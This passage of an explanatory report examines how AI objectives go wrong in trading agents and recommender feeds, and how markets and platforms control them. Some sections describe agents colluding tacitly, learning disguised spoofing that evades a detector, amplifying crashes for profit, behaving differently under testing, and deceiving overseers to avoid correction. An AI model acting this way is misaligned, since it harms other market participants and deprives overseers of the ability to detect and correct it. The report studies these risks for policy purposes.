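which is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The example shows how both figures can be right. A cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so getting three quarters of the way there means a profit of $17.50, or about 9% extra.

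### Punishment through prices

When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the last price reveals roughly how much the speculators bought. Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period, in which it gained and its rival lost. In the next period both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual, then drifted back to their cautious strategies.

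In another test, the researchers disturbed the price by different amounts. The agents ignored a small disturbance and reacted about equally to medium and large ones, as if they responded only above a threshold. When the researchers hid the last period's price from the agents, Δ fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence that reactions to past prices sustained the extra profits.

In the example, a return to competition costs each speculator $2 per period. Weighted by 0.95, one period costs $1.90, which isn't enough to deter a speculator who can gain $2.25 by deviating from collusion. Two periods cost about $3.70, which is enough. The agents' punishments also lasted about two periods, although they were much weaker in the second.

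The algorithms reach this arrangement without reasoning about their rivals. Early on, while everyone trades at random, large orders earn the most on average, so both agents begin by placing them. These orders cause large price movements, and the agents learn to assign a low value to the situation that follows. Occasionally, the last price movement is modest. A large order then leads back to the low-value situation, so its estimated value falls until a small order looks better. Once both agents switch to small orders, their higher profits reinforce the change. They still place large orders after a large price movement, which serves as the threat.

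### Caution learned by mistake

Dou and colleagues prove that such threats can't sustain collusion when noise is high or information-insensitive investors are few, because prices then reveal too little about what rivals did. Their simulated agents also earned more than the competitive profit in those markets, but for a different reason.

Suppose a large order earns $16 on average and a small one $15.50, ignoring later periods. One large order loses $84 because of bad luck with the noise traders. With α at 0.01, the estimate for large orders drops from $16 to $15, so the agent switches to small ones and has little chance to correct the estimate. If the order had instead earned $116 through good luck, the estimate would have risen to $17. The agent would have kept placing large orders, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards $16.

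Only unlucky results therefore do lasting damage to an estimate. Large orders are affected more because their profits vary more with the noise. When both agents wrongly learn to avoid large orders, each profits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

| | Price threats | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Low noise and many information-insensitive investors | High noise, or few such investors |
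| If one agent trades more aggressively | Both do so in the next period | The rival does not react |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profit | More collusion | Little effect |

Collusion of either kind makes prices less informative. In the example, competing speculators move the price by $8 of the extra $12, and a cartel moves it by only $6. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. When total purchases fall from 8 units to 6, this measure falls by 44%. They also find larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning that a random order has a larger effect on the market maker's holdings. Colluding traders therefore earn more while doing less to make prices accurate, the benefit usually cited in defence of profit-seeking traders.

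The other participants pay for the extra profit. In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In a high-noise market, the speculators earned the same, but those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He says the word means a secret agreement and connotes wrongdoing, but in their abstract they rule out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

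Their paper instead defines collusion by behaviour. Traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" in this sense. The definition partly answers the objection that this is how markets work. Informed traders ordinarily limit their trades to avoid moving the price against themselves, but the competitive benchmark already accounts for that. In the example, each competitor stops at 4 units for this reason, and collusion is the further cut to 3.

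Brown's objection applies more strongly to the learning bias. An agent that avoids large orders by mistake isn't threatening anyone or responding to a threat, and it would earn more if it learned better. Dou and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington on whether the legal test for collusion should be an explicit agreement or high prices maintained through reward and punishment. Neither mechanism meets the first test, and only price threats could meet the second.

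### Whether it would survive in a real market

The agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second and six and a half hours of trading a day, that would take between about three years and more than 8,000 years. At one period per millisecond, the fastest session would take less than a day and the slowest about eight and a half years. The market and the agents' rivals would have to stay the same throughout. A firm could train its agent in a simulator first, but the agent would learn to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones might behave differently.

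The number of speculators also matters. The main results are for two, and in the low-noise market Δ declined once there were four or more.

Competition between firms to improve their algorithms might also remove the learning bias. A lower forgetting rate makes an agent's estimates more accurate, and in a noisy market it can let the agent profit at the expense of a rival with a higher rate. But when Dou and colleagues ran a further simulation in which agents chose their own forgetting rates, the agents often settled on high ones, because both are worse off when both lower their rates. It is doubtful that rival firms would do the same, since a firm's engineers can't count on others to keep their rates high.

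Dou and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and note that trading algorithms in use may not rely on Q-learning. They cite evidence from outside finance, including Assad and others' study of German petrol stations, that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. But petrol stations post their prices where nearby rivals can see them, while a trader on an exchange faces many anonymous rivals.

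### Traders built on language models

An agent built on a large language model raises a different problem because it may have no written objective. In slides for *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira observes that such trading, unlike conventional algorithmic trading, has no clear rules or objective function. A user can tell the model to maximise returns, but its behaviour also depends on its training text. Text describing spoofing as illegal might lead the model to avoid it, or text explaining how spoofing works might let the model spoof without having to discover the method. Byrd's result doesn't show which is more likely, because that agent started with no information about markets or law.

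Lopez Lira studies these models by letting them trade with each other in a simulated stock market. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a similar project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. *Project Logos* (2026) places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers. BIS plans to compare them with simple rule-based traders, find out what makes the language-model agents act alike, and test whether they amplify shocks. At launch, BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

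Trading agents acting alike is a particular concern with language models because many firms may use the same few models. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a presentation by the European Union's markets regulator, found that 81% of the uses of generative AI it examined relied on commercial models. That figure covers many kinds of financial firm and isn't specific to trading. If several funds' agents respond to the same bad news by selling, the price could fall much further than the news justifies, even though none of the funds gains from the fall.

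### An agent that profits from instability

In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagines a trading agent called Flo that earns its return by predicting how other traders will behave. Flo does best when supply and demand shift suddenly. It might therefore learn to make such shifts larger or more frequent, and so have an incentive to amplify any shock that hits the market.

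Suppose bad news takes a share from $100 to $98, and other funds have standing instructions to sell if it falls to $97. An agent sells 10,000 borrowed shares at an average of $97.50, which pushes the price to $97 and triggers those instructions. The price falls to $94, and the agent buys the shares back at an average of $94.50, making $30,000. On a quiet day, with no such instructions near the market price, the same sales would earn nothing. A firm that tested its agent only on quiet days would never see this behaviour, and Hall warns that the incentive could stay hidden until a shock came.

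Every order in the example is genuine, so a detector trained on spoofing might miss it. Hall points out that human traders already have the same incentive, which regulators deal with through rules on market abuse. He calls his analysis an extended thought experiment and says it concerns future agents, not anything he was seeing in markets at the time. Dou and colleagues' simulations, which he cites, support his related worry about collusion, but they don't test whether an agent would learn to worsen a shock.

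The Bank returned to the subject in a June speech, *Agents of change*, in which Breeden (2026) warns that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals or from public policy. This risk is broader than Hall's, since agents can worsen a crash by all selling at once even if none has learned that crashes are profitable.

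### What firms have deployed

Breeden says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She cites *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body that sets standards of conduct for wholesale markets. When it announced the review, FMSB said the use of more advanced AI in these markets was at a relatively early stage.

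Other regulators' findings are more mixed. ESMA finds that some firms have introduced AI into portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but that adoption is uneven. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch regulator AFM, describes AI as reshaping every stage of trading, amplifying existing risks to market integrity and creating new ones.

"AI" in such reports covers much more than agents that learn from profit. Hall cites an earlier AFM survey of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among them, but they mostly used simple statistical methods to make predictions from features such as the balance of orders. Most thought reinforcement learning might be promising later. Hall also understood that firms were using deep learning to look for trading signals and then building those signals into more predictable programs. Such a program can't discover spoofing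 by itself, because it doesn't choose its orders by trial and error. There is some reinforcement learning in live markets, however. Dou and colleagues mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it.

Byrd, Dou and colleagues, Hall and Breeden don't document any live agent that learned to manipulate a market unprompted. Sarao's program, by contrast, carried out a strategy he had chosen. The closest thing to a live report is a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Dou and colleagues repeat the remark but give no example.

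The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. Byrd used a simulation partly because public market data is anonymous, so outsiders can't link a false bid to the sale that profited from it. Tacit collusion would be even harder to detect, because each order looks like ordinary caution. Dou and colleagues could identify it because they knew the competitive profit, could force an agent to deviate from the collusive strategy, and could remove its record of past prices. To do the same, a regulator would need the firms' agents and a realistic market to run them in.

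## Whether a better objective can be written

Byrd reduced an agent's spoofing by changing its reward, which suggests that designers might fix a bad objective instead of policing the system that pursues it. Platforms have tried this for longer than trading firms have. YouTube and Facebook have each replaced their main measure of success, and each new measure rewarded something its designers had not intended.

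### YouTube's clicks, minutes and stars

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos based on how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. Videos with misleading thumbnails did well because a viewer who left after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. The company then switched to watch time. Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, but total viewing time rose immediately.

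With the new measure, YouTube stopped rewarding clicks that led to little viewing and began rewarding videos that kept people on the site. It explained later that year that it favoured videos which lengthened the whole session, including whatever the viewer watched next. It took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, an inference that fails in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content. Some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others lengthened them to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might not work.

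Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, later acknowledged a fault in watch time, describing in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) how he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) had reported that YouTube was developing a "quality watch time" measure, partly to answer critics who called the site addictive. By 2021 the company was using "valued watchtime", which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five in surveys. A model predicts the ratings that other viewers would have given.

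Satisfaction is also a flawed objective. Goodrow gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore added a separate check, in which human evaluators assess videos for accuracy and possible harm. A model extends their assessments to every video, and the recommender demotes those the model classes as borderline. When this began in 2019, Americans' viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. Earlier, demoting tabloid-style videos had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both figures come from YouTube.

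YouTube no longer describes its target as a single measure. Todd Beaupré, a senior director there, said in September 2026 that the aim is long-term value, judged by whether people return and feel that they got value from the site. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he added that the weights vary by person and device, so watch time may count for more on a television and likes may count for more on a phone. Varying the weights makes the formula harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check. Viewers may also return out of a habit they regret, so return visits alone don't show that they are satisfied.

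### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook changed its product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares.

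The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

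But the formula gave a furious comment as many points as a friendly one. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of BuzzFeed's own posts, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments were worth as much as 480,000 likes. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

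Some corrections had little effect on engagement. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half, and finally to zero in September 2020. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click "angry" to show dislike, although this brought them more of the content they disliked. Once the weight was zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active. Activity may have held steady because angry clicks were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, the angry clicks carried only about 3% as much weight as the likes.

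Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. A lone full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people used it to push posts up the feed. Penalties for harmful posts were flawed because scores had no cap. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion, and a post with that score stayed at the top even after a penalty halved it.

A correction with larger drawbacks was to remove "downstream MSI", a term that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Facebook removed the term for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but Facebook would still use MSI, the faulty measure, to decide whether to adopt it. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal, recorded that "we wouldn't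 launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Removing the term from selected topics also depends on recognising those topics. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan, proposed a month-long test of removing the term from all posts in countries at risk of violence. The stated reason was that Facebook's classifier missed many civic posts there.

### When the survey is wrong

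In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell find a common pattern in repairs like these. Engineers notice a bad outcome, collect labelled examples, train a model to recognise it and adjust the ranking. They deal with one problem at a time, and solving it can create another that is harder to measure. For instance, optimising for time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

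Asking users directly about value in a survey seems to be a more general fix. In the three-item feed, where each video scored minutes + w × value, B, the best video for the user, ranked first once w exceeded about 1.33, provided the values were accurate. The table uses w = 1.5 and a biased survey that records C's value as +1 instead of −3.

| Item | Minutes | True value | Score with true value | Surveyed value | Score with surveyed value |
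|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +2 | 13 | +2 | 13 |
| B | 6 | +5 | 13.5 | +5 | 13.5 |
| C | 14 | −3 | 9.5 | +1 | 15.5 |

The worst video wins again, and the designers have a satisfaction score that tells them all is well.

An error of this size can occur even if everyone who responds is honest. Suppose 100 people watch C, and 20 value it at +9 and 80 at −6, for an average of −3. If 35% of the happy viewers and 10% of the unhappy ones answer the survey, there will be seven answers of +9 and eight of −6, which average +1.

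YouTube checks its rating model against survey answers that it kept out of the training data. This shows how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer, but it wouldn't reveal whether everyone else would rate videos differently. Giving the survey more weight helps only if the survey still ranks the videos correctly. If C is recorded at +1, B ranks first again once the weight w exceeds 2, but if C is recorded at +5 or higher, no weight would put B first.

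Questionnaire answers are also scarce. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong assumptions about causes, or training on stored data. If a model predicts satisfaction mainly from watch time, the new objective may differ little from the old one.

### Approval from opposed groups

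People's ratings of political posts partly reflect which side a post is on, as Milli and colleagues' timelines of top-rated tweets showed. One response is to promote posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X uses such a rule to choose which Community Notes, explanations written by users, to show under a post.

Suppose 80% of users belong to one political camp and 20% to another. A simple version of the rule ranks posts by the lower of the two camps' approval rates.

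| Post | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan attack | 70% | 5% | 57% | 5% |
| Accurate but unwelcome finding | 75% | 15% | 63% | 15% |
| Report on a local festival | 50% | 45% | 49% | 45% |

The festival post ranks last by overall approval but first by the lower of the two camps' approval rates. Under the second rule, the attack loses the advantage its larger audience gave it, but so does the accurate finding, because agreement across camps isn't the same as truth. The rule also depends on which division the designers measure, since a post insulting a small religious minority might please both political camps.

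The rankings in Stray, Baker and colleagues' field trial slightly reduced polarisation on average, but they are only indirect evidence for this rule, because a post can be constructive in tone without both camps approving of it.

### Charging for changes in preferences

Surveys and cross-group approval both rely on users' judgements, which a recommender may have altered. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating such changes before deployment and training the recommender to avoid them.

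They first train a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model predicts each choice by way of an estimate of the user's current preferences, so it also learns how preferences move. Engineers can then run a new recommender on simulated users. For each item chosen, the training objective adds up three values:

- its value under the preferences the user has at that moment
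- its value under the preferences the user started with
- its value under the preferences the user would have developed if shown items at random, which stands in for natural change

Bob disliked conspiracy theories until a recommender converted him, and he would now value another conspiracy theory at +100. Under his original preferences, its value is −100. Under his natural preferences, it is also −100 if he wouldn't have converted on his own. The three values add up to −100, so converting him no longer raises the recommender's score.

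The experiment compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that planned ahead by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average totals for 1,000 simulated sessions.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
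| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planner moved users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, much as Russell feared. The penalty cut the planner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a platform probably would not. Many deployed recommenders mainly predict the next response, so the fairer comparison for them is with the short-sighted version, which had only about 8% more engagement than the penalised planner.

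The higher sums are unsurprising, since the penalised recommenders were trained to raise them. It is more encouraging that the penalised planner still scored higher when the researchers trained and judged both planners using only the learned model of users. But that model estimated the unpenalised planner's sum at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have underestimated the damage.

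The researchers simulated all the users and chose a setting in which a planner would manipulate them. They also assumed that they knew how preferences turn into choices. The penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it would discourage a recommender from helping a beginner to enjoy difficult music. Applying it to real people would require records of how they change over months. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that there is little or no published research on users' experience of recommenders over time. It describes POPROX, a news service that researchers can use for studies. Its continuing readers answer repeated surveys, which could help fill the gap.

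### The written objective as evidence

A designer who writes "maximise minutes" usually has familiar videos in mind. In inverse reward design, which Rudner and Toner describe, the system treats the written objective as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants. It keeps several candidates for the true objective and favours those under which the written one would have worked well in the designer's test cases:

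P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true, test cases) × P(true)

Suppose the designers tested a feed on familiar videos, and the ones people watched longest were also the best. Then a new kind of endless series appears that would hold a viewer for 14 minutes. The series is worth 14 if every minute watched is good, but −10 if minutes are good only for familiar videos. The tests fit both objectives equally well, and a familiar 10-minute video is worth 10 under either. A system that follows the written objective literally maximises minutes and shows the series. A system that gives each objective a 50% chance of being right values the series at 2 and shows the familiar video. It would switch to the series only if the probability that every minute is good rose above five in six.

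Rudner and Toner report that this kind of uncertainty has made systems more risk-averse and more inclined to seek correction. The same caution would hold back an excellent new format until somebody approved it. The method also can't protect an outcome that none of the candidate objectives includes, such as sleep. And it infers what the objective's writer wanted, so a system might correctly conclude from the weights in a company's objective that the company wanted engagement.

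Stray and colleagues suggest using the method to find combinations of metrics that reflect what people intend. Rudner and Toner warn that the available methods are either hard to implement or too costly for many systems, and that none guarantees a correct specification.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Current language models do know such things, she says, but developers have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the objective. Asking the model is not reliable either, because its answer to a moral question can change with the wording.

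### Teaching a trading agent the rule book

Hall is cautiously optimistic about training trading agents to respect the rules on market abuse. He draws on work by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, in which a language model judged its own answers against a written "constitution" and learned from those judgements. Regulators or exchanges could require firms to use their rule books in the same way. Hall isn't sure a requirement is needed, because managers are already accountable for what their algorithms do. Each firm would have to fit the rules to its own model, update the training whenever the agent departed from what regulators intended, and keep repeating the training so that the agent didn't forget it.

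An agent that learns only from numbers can't read a rule book, so somebody has to translate each rule into a penalty, as Byrd did for spoofing. The agent then learns only from the violations that are detected. In the earlier example, a false order earned $50. Suppose training deducts $1,000 whenever a detector flags one. If the detector flags 10% of false orders, spoofing loses $50 on average and the agent has reason to stop. But if changing the size or timing of its orders cuts the rate to 2%, spoofing earns $30 on average. If the agent happens to find such a change, training will favour disguised spoofing over honest trading.

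Hall therefore wants firms to test whether an agent values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". One such test would be to switch off the detector in a simulated market and check whether the false orders return. This would work well on a simple learner, but a language model might recognise the test. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real use.

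Knowing the rules may also make a badly motivated agent harder to correct. Dragan argues that a model which mistakes its goal for what people want has no reason to hide its actions, so people can see the problem and intervene, but a model that knows people would object has an incentive to deceive them so that they don't stop it. If a firm teaches a trading agent the rules but still rewards it only for profit, the agent learns which orders are forbidden, and its reward doesn't fall if it places them undetected.

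### Public aims in a private objective

Breeden raises the broader question of whether agents' objectives could include the aims of public policy, and says the Bank of England's simulation work with BIS and the Bundesbank can explore it. For financial stability, the reward might become

reward = profit − trading costs − λ × risk − μ × disruption

where μ (mu) sets the price of disturbing the market. In the earlier example of an agent that profits from a crash, it made $30,000 by turning a fall to $98 into a fall to $94. If disruption means the extra fall in dollars, any μ above $7,500 makes this unprofitable.

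Someone has to measure the extra fall. Designers can do this in a simulator by running the day again without the agent, but they can't rerun a day in a live market. Charging for every price movement instead would penalise honest traders whose orders make prices more accurate. A shared formula could also make agents act alike. If disruption rose past some level and they all stopped trading at once, the market would lose buyers when they were most needed.

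Few firms would adopt such a term unless others did too. Hall observes that capital moves to whichever traders perform best, so a firm that gave up profit for stability would tend to lose investors to firms that didn't.

### What a repair costs and who chooses it

Better objectives have removed particular faults, sometimes without reducing engagement. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding anger, and YouTube gained viewing time when it demoted tabloid videos. Other repairs give up much of what the original objective maximised. Byrd's agent kept about a third of its profit once its reward discouraged spoofing, and showing B instead of C in the three-item feed loses eight of 14 minutes. A company that will not accept lower engagement will make only the first kind of repair and leave the faults that earn it the most in place.

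Stray and colleagues add that the problems that get fixed are those designers notice, often because the problems affect people in their own circles. They describe an alternative at a volunteer food-delivery service, where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities. The models then voted on decisions by ranking the options, with more points for higher places. The resulting system distributed food better, and people thought it was fairer. Stray and colleagues also suggest showing users a summary of their past month's recommendations and, once users have reflected on it, asking whether the recommendations matched their goals.

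Methods like these could better estimate what a video is worth to its viewers. They would not determine w, the number of minutes a platform should give up for each unit of that value, because a high w would benefit users but hurt the owner. A trading firm and the rest of its market have the same conflict over μ.

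## How control has worked in feeds and in markets

Regulators have imposed controls on automated trading since the flash crash of 2010 and have more recently begun to impose them on feeds. A control protects people only if whoever operates it can see the harm, can act before most of it happens, and has a reason to act. Markets have the longer record of controls, including one failure that investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute.

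### Limits, kill functions and circuit breakers

A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on each order before it reaches the exchange. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to run these checks. They must block any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker has to keep control of the checks, so a customer can't switch off the limits on its own trading agent.

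European Union rules in force since January 2018 put similar duties on the trading firm. Its software must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated trades, a strategy must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Alerts about problems must appear within five seconds. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange.

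Exchanges run circuit breakers, which halt trading in response to price moves. If the price of a large US company's shares reaches a limit, typically 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. Falls in the index halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

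A circuit breaker can interrupt a crash even if nobody knows the cause. But it won't stop an agent from losing its owner's money at near-normal prices, so firms need their own limits.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened. Knight's software for sending orders to exchanges ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on only seven, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That program split a customer's order into many small ones. It should have stopped once they had filled the original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the code and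 hadn't retested the program.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders without counting how many had already gone through. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff could have seen the fault before it cost Knight any money. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software blocked orders to enforce it. Another system displayed the firm's positions but relied on somebody watching the screen.

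Knight's engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old program then started on those servers too. Stopping all orders before looking for the cause would have greatly reduced the loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have saved roughly $410 million.

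Knight's problem was a faulty software update, but a working position limit would have stopped a badly trained agent just as well, because the limit applies whatever the cause. The Market Access Rule had already been in force for a year, but Knight was its own broker, so it was responsible for checking its own orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule.

Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop. Its trading also distorted prices for other people trading the same shares. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

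### When the owner profits

A kill function is of little use when the person who controls it profits from the misconduct. Navinder Sarao, for example, could have switched off his spoofing program at any time on the day of the flash crash. Ordinary pre-trade limits are also a weak defence against spoofing, because they check the price and size of single orders, and spoofing is a pattern of placing and cancelling orders.

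An exchange can see that pattern in its records, and a regulator can combine records from several exchanges. The EU also requires trading firms to monitor their own orders for signs of manipulation, but a firm that profits from spoofing has a reason to monitor them leniently. Outsiders have more reason to be strict but may take far longer to act. British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash.

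### Halting many agents at once

All these controls rely on people setting rules in advance. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She thinks regulators may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability, and asks whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do.

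She raises the possibility of a guardrail, such as a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is exploring such switches. The speech is more tentative and says only that the Bank's simulations with BIS and the Bundesbank "can also explore" whether markets need them. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that pose a systemic risk, but that the risk could rise rapidly.

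A switch that stopped every AI agent at once could make a crash worse, because those agents may be supplying most of the bids. Suppose buyers have offered to take 10,000 shares at prices between $19.90 and $20.00, and agents built on the same model placed the bids for 8,000 of them. Someone can sell 5,000 shares without pushing the price below $19.90. If a switch removes the agents, bids for only 2,000 shares remain, and the seller has to accept much lower prices for the rest. That fall may trigger loss limits at other firms, whose agents also stop bidding.

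During the flash crash, many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved sharply, as their owners had intended, according to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC. The pauses protected individual firms but together removed buyers from the market. Bids for S&P 500 futures shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The futures exchange's safeguard then stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

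The five-second pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate pauses mostly removed buyers. Halting everyone does not always calm a market, though. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the breaker was probably not the only cause of the falls.

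A switch for AI agents would therefore need intermediate settings. A regulator could slow the agents' selling, let them place only orders that reduce their holdings, or pause the whole market briefly while firms check their systems. The regulator would also have to know which agents to stop. EU rules already require firms to identify the algorithm behind each order, but that identifier doesn't show whether different firms' algorithms depend on the same commercial language model.

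### User controls on feeds

Users are well placed to notice when a feed has kept them up too late, and they have some control over what it shows them, but the buttons don't always do what they expect. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, Ricks and McCrosky recruited more than 22,000 YouTube users to install a browser extension that let them reject recommended videos. The extension sent YouTube one kind of feedback for each person, or none for those in the control group. The researchers then counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and "not interested" prevented only 11%. YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics.

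A later study found the same button much more effective. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage, but had little effect on the recommendations beside each video. The accounts pressed the button more persistently than most people would, and they had no other history of viewing that topic. The two results are compatible if the button has a large effect only after many presses.

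In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% had never heard of the button. About 83% of the others had used it, or 46% of the whole sample. Some of them may have pressed it only once, whereas the accounts needed repeated presses to clear a topic.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a larger choice. The biggest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile users, meaning it doesn't use personal data to predict what they will like. There are few public figures on how many Europeans use this option. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, about three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, but people who join a paid experiment may not be typical.

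How easily people can keep the feed they chose also matters. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta, whose apps switched users back to the personalised feed after they had chosen another. It ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice. A control that resets itself fails the test of persistence that Li and colleagues proposed for AI agents.

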